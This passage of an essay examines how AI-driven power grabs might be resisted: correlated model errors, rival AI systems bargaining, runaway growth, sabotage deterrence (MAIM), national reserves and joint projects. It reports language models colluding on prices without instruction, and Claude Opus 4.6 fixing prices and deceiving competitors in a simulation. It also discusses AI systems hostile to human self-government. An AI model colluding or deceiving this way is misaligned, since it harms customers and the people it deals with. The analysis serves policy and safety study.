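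Models from rival companies also make similar errors when they forecast events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro suggests that the companies train on much of the same text and use similar methods.

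Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. On yes-or-no questions, even independent guesses can have correlated errors, because if an event happens, everyone who gave it a low chance is wrong in the same direction. The models were also from the GPT-4o generation, which newer systems have since replaced.

Neither study measured goals, and two systems can make the same mistakes but have different goals. If goals were similarly correlated, though, a second system might offer little protection against the first. To use invented figures, suppose AI systems A and B each have a 30 percent chance of turning out hostile to human self-government. If the systems are independent and A is hostile, there is still a 70 percent chance that B is not. If B is hostile in 80 percent of the cases in which A is, that chance falls to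 20 percent.

Reasoning alike could also help rival systems make deals. If A and B had the same information and drew the same conclusions from it, they would agree on who was likely to win a war, and so would be less likely to fight through misjudgement.

Simulated markets offer more direct evidence that AI systems can cooperate at other people's expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. Nobody told the models to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went. In a real market, customers would have paid these higher prices.

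Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described a more open case in February 2026. While running a simulated vending-machine business, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices. In the same game, it also misled them by steering them toward expensive suppliers.

Different models behave differently in such tests. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had models play a game in which each player could give up resources so that another player gained more than the giver lost. Over successive generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than groups of GPT-4o agents.

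These experiments show that some language models can reach arrangements with one another, sometimes without instructions to do so. They are much weaker evidence of how rival systems with armies would behave. The games have simple rules, and a model that loses one does not lose its territory or its existence. The models were also trained on a great deal of text about price wars and cartels, so they may be imitating businesspeople. A more informative experiment would test whether models trained to protect a third party would still betray it when a rival offered good terms.

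### An ally as strong as the ruler

People's prospects would be much better if B wanted them to govern themselves and was about as strong as A, because bargaining could then free them without an invasion. Suppose that the land and resources people need are worth 0.05 to A, and that A has no other interest in keeping them. B could offer A 0.55 of the whole prize and take the other 0.45, including the part that people need. A would accept, because it expects only 0.5 from war. B could then give people their 0.05 and keep 0.4 for itself.

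If A realised how much B cared about people, it might threaten to harm them unless B conceded more. Concern for people would also make war worse for B, because many of them might die. If B's losses from war rose from 0.1 to 0.2, B would expect only 0.2 from fighting, and A could demand as much as 0.8. B's position would be stronger if it could shield people from an attack, or if A believed that B never gave in to threats.

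If the two systems fought and B won, B would have defeated the only power able to restrain it. People would then depend on its willingness to give up control. B would have some advantages over the foreign armies that occupied Cambodia or Iraq. It would have no voters at home tired of paying for the occupation, and it could spend decades helping people learn to run their own institutions. It could hand over schools and local courts first, then the power grid and the army. An aligned system could therefore be a true ally, and Fearon's model does not rule this out.

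It is hard to see where such a system would come from if people had already lost control everywhere. An AI system that wanted people to govern themselves would presumably start with the people around it. If it ran a state, its people would soon be in charge, and that state would no longer be part of the uniform order. If it did not run a state, it might lack the weapons and industry to challenge a system that did. The most likely ally of this kind is therefore an AI system working for a country whose people still govern themselves, and how much it could help others would depend on what that country was willing to risk.

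## Whether rival states can remain a capable outside

People still govern several countries that have strong armies and advanced AI. If a small group used AI to seize power in one of these countries tomorrow, the others would have bases from which to intervene and, at first, the means to do so. How long they kept those means would depend largely on how fast the seized country pulled ahead.

### How a lead could become too large to reverse

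Suppose countries A and B have economies of equal size when a group takes over A. From then on, A's economy doubles every year and B's doubles every two years. After two years, A's economy is twice the size of B's. After six years, A's has grown 64-fold and B's 8-fold, so A's is 8 times as large. After fourteen years, it is 128 times as large.

In this example, B's economy grows faster than any large economy ever has, so its leaders might see little reason to hurry. But defeating Germany in the Second World War took almost four years after the Soviet Union entered, and in that much time A's economy would become almost four times as large as B's.

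Tom Davidson explains how such different growth rates could arise in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace:

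*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

If two countries that do not trade have economies of 60 and 40, and *k* is 0.001 with time in years, they initially grow at 6 and 4 percent a year. The larger economy starts at 1.5 times the size of the smaller and reaches 2.25 times after ten years, 6 times after fifteen and 13.5 times after sixteen. A few months later the equation makes the larger economy infinite, so the equation can apply only until physical limits slow growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

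He also raises several objections. Countries trade, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other three-quarters could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country would need more than half of world output before it could cut itself off and still pull ahead. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share of the world economy rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

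Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its earlier level. But an economy that doubled every year would recover in about nineteen months, and a ruler who wanted lasting dominance might accept the loss.

Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries can copy the leader. He notes that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a single published graph made it much easier for others to build something similar. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. Their systems might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that were very profitable for its own companies.

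A group that had seized power in a coup could do this more easily. If obedient AI ran the government and much of the economy, there would be few independent firms or voters to object. The country whose people most needed outside help might therefore be the one best able to outgrow the states that could provide it.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that copying would get harder. Once AI systems did the research, no human employees would know the secrets, so foreign governments would have nobody to bribe or recruit. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But German workers could still take a robot apart to copy it, no matter who had designed it.

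Countries might also refuse to help one bloc leave the rest behind, for fear of being left behind themselves later. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

He tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. The leading country could then make its advantage permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

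The AI gap between the United States and China is still fairly small. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind in 2025. In December 2026 the best open Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest public American ones. That comparison leaves out the more capable models that leading developers have not released, so the real gap could be larger.

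A gap of a few months would matter more if progress sped up. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times today's pace, a country six months behind would lack technology that now takes five years to develop. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that countries that fall behind might find it practically impossible to catch up while such growth continues.

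### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Davidson doesn't consider whether other countries would use force to stop one country from pulling ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that they would. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Those rivals would therefore try to sabotage the project first. They could corrupt the AI's training, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. If every government expected this, none would have much to gain from a bid for dominance.

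Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to punish an attack, whereas under MAIM it strikes before its rival has attacked anyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until governments could agree on limits that inspectors could check. Meanwhile governments would tell one another which projects they considered intolerable and how their responses would escalate. The original proposal also recommends building data centres far from cities.

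If deterrence worked, no state would get so far ahead that the others could no longer resist it, but governments would have to know what their rivals were doing. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials by releasing R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. A government that misses a breakthrough may find that it can no longer resist its rival, while one that mistakes a new cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project may start a needless war. Spying also gives a government secrets it can use in its own AI projects, so its rival may not believe that it is only monitoring them.

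Wildeford and Delaney add that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because it advances in small steps and no single step looks worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people would stand out. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the gap could be days or weeks.

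Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is only weak evidence for MAIM, because a rival loses little by leaving the grid alone but might think that it was giving up control of the world if it stopped building superintelligence.

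The threat of sabotage might not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney point to a 2018 American policy document that allowed for a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons, a criticism Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They also fear that each government would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

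Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation would at least give them options short of war. They are probably right about the temptation, but it is much less clear that announcing the threat in advance would make an attack less likely, since it might also lead governments to hide their projects.

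A government could also spread its computing over many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and costly, because leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off a lot of heat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if governments managed it anyway, secret sabotage would stop working and only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, because governments could deliberately make their projects easier to observe and sabotage. A reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that governments might agree to keep their computing in a few large centres for this reason.

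Sabotage would be of limited use to people whose country had already fallen to a group with AI. It could slow the country's growth and give outsiders more time, but as with the air strikes on Iran, somebody would still have to take over the government. It might also disable the systems that run the hospitals and the food supply.

### When every power can hold its own territory

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if every state leaves its AI open to attack, including the states that might one day help others. Strong defences would protect those states, but they would also protect any ruler who had them.

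In his earlier essay for Forethought, MacAskill uses "defence-dominance" to mean that holding territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it. Even weak states could then keep out strong ones.

Nuclear weapons already have much of this effect. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI will not change this. An attacker could never rehearse destroying another country's whole arsenal under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its missiles unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. A perfect shield against nuclear weapons would be just as hard to test. Even a state with a huge economic lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

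If Fearon is right, country B could survive when A was eight or even a hundred times as large. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that superintelligence could overcome nuclear defences, in which case B might stay independent only as long as A chose to leave it alone. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, points out that leaders will act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its missiles were about to become useless might still attack first.

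B's survival would not free anyone in A, because the group that seized A would also have nuclear weapons and B could not safely invade. The outside risk in the formula for a regime's expected life would drop to nearly zero, as it would under a world government, even though many independent countries remained.

Those countries would still be worth having because their own citizens would remain free and people who escaped from A would have somewhere to go. B could impose sanctions or support A's exiles, though this pressure would weaken as machines replaced the people A's rulers needed. Strong defences would thus limit the spread of a loss of control but do little to end it. Whoever governed each country when its defences became unbeatable would probably keep governing it, so people would need to be in charge before then.

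### Reserves that countries could keep on purpose

Governments could prepare for a time when they or their neighbours need rescuing. They could maintain computing and energy supplies that no rival controls, essential services that can run without AI, and a pool of people who know how to work without it.

| Reserve | Condition it would help to meet |
|---|---|
| Independent chips, data centres and power stations | A base outside the ruler's control, and enough means to prevail |
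| Power, water, communications and military command that can run without AI | A base that keeps working after an attack or an AI failure |
| People who can run services, check AI systems and govern | Someone inside who is able to take power back |

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI. But location alone would not make a country independent. Its data centre would be of little use against a rival if it needed that rival's software updates, or if its AI came from that rival and might refuse to act against its makers.

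States that control part of the supply chain can also use it to exert pressure. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill suggests that countries outside a leading AI project could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment unless they got a copy of the AI. This would work only while the leader still needed the equipment.

The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid showed the value of systems that people can run by hand. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers by taking over the computers of three electricity companies. Workers drove to the substations, switched the equipment to manual control and restored the supply within hours, because the old switches still worked and the staff knew how to use them. An AI-run grid might have no manual switches, or staff who could use them, unless somebody had paid to keep both.

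Mazarr proposes this kind of preparation for a whole society, including practice at working with damaged systems. He would also hide, disperse and duplicate the country's AI infrastructure so that no attacker could expect to destroy it in one strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster, whoever develops advanced AI first. Another analysis from RAND suggests that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it coped better with the accidents and disruption that followed. If so, a country that fell behind for a while could still help others.

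Human skills matter most in the country that needs rescuing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count a loss of influence as permanent only when people have no realistic way of restoring it. People can delegate a great deal without losing influence permanently, provided they can replace the systems they use and have institutions able to reverse the delegation. But skills fade without practice. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after the navy had dropped the training, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation. Some officers still knew how to teach it, but after generations of AI government there might be nobody left to teach the skills people would need.

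None of these reserves gives an outsider a motive. A treaty might help, as it did in the Gambia. Yahya Jammeh had ruled the country for 22 years when he lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave. The West African bloc ECOWAS had committed its members to oppose unconstitutional rule. Its troops crossed from Senegal in January, and Jammeh went into exile within days. Adama Barrow, the election's winner, was waiting in Senegal to take over. But the Gambia is small and almost surrounded by Senegal. When soldiers overthrew the elected president of Niger in 2023, ECOWAS threatened to intervene but never did.

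Reserves cost money every year and may never be needed, so a government racing its rivals would be tempted to cut them. If a small group took over a democracy that had hidden and hardened its AI infrastructure, those precautions would also protect the group from outsiders. Splitting control of the infrastructure among several domestic institutions would make this harder, though it could also slow the response to a foreign attack.

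### Many rivals or one joint project

If several strong powers remain, somebody could still intervene, but those powers might fight or race one another. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as their systems become more capable. A RAND study concludes that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma, each speeding up for fear that the other will gain a decisive lead. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether a country might go to war to stop a rival from developing advanced AI first.

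Sarah Kreps is less worried about speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival has come, because governments are then most likely to misjudge each other. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Her argument depends on openness, but governments that expect the winner to dominate the world have strong reasons for secrecy.

How long the rivalry lasts also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a world of several AI powers has a 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophic war or accident. The cumulative chance is about 18 percent over twenty years and 63 percent over a century. Suppose also that putting a single authority in charge carries a one-off 20 percent risk of permanent tyranny and no other danger. If the two disasters are equally bad, rivalry is safer over periods of up to about 22 years, and the single authority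 is safer over longer ones. If survivors of a war could rebuild but nobody could escape the tyranny, rivalry would be worth keeping for longer.

Governments could also try to make the rivalry safer. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects while both make those projects harder to destroy. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither country would gain total dominance all at once. If he is wrong, the promises might not hold once one country takes a sudden lead.

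*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that states use mechanisms built into AI chips to give other countries firmer assurances. A state might guarantee, for example, that its AI would not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, even if its economy grew much larger than theirs. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Inspectors could then check one without learning all the secrets of the other.

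In *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill considers the possibility that, if AI improved very quickly, the first project to match human abilities might soon be able to disarm every other military power and become a world government in practice. He argues that this strengthens the case for a joint project run by a coalition of democratic governments rather than one run by a private company, which would answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders. If one government in the coalition became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

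MacAskill would give each member a fixed share of the votes, weighted by country, because if every person had an equal vote, a government might gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. The arrangement would also expire after a set number of years. He cites Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. Countries outside the project would receive a large share of the benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, he warns, they might steal the AI, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project. He holds these views weakly and does not claim that a joint project would be best all things considered.

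His proposal would also reduce the number of possible outsiders. He points out that a coalition would have more military power than a single country, fewer potential enemies, and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Other countries would find it harder to force the coalition to share its AI. Caplan's warning about world government applies here, since a joint project that turned into a tyranny might have no free rival left. The expiry date might not help much if members renewed the arrangement during one emergency after another.

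The members could act as outsiders to one another if they kept enough independence. Each would need its own copy of the AI, data centres and power stations on its own territory, armed forces that did not depend on the shared system, and a right to leave. A member with all of these could resist if another member took over the project. It could also leave and start a race, one of the dangers the project would exist to prevent.
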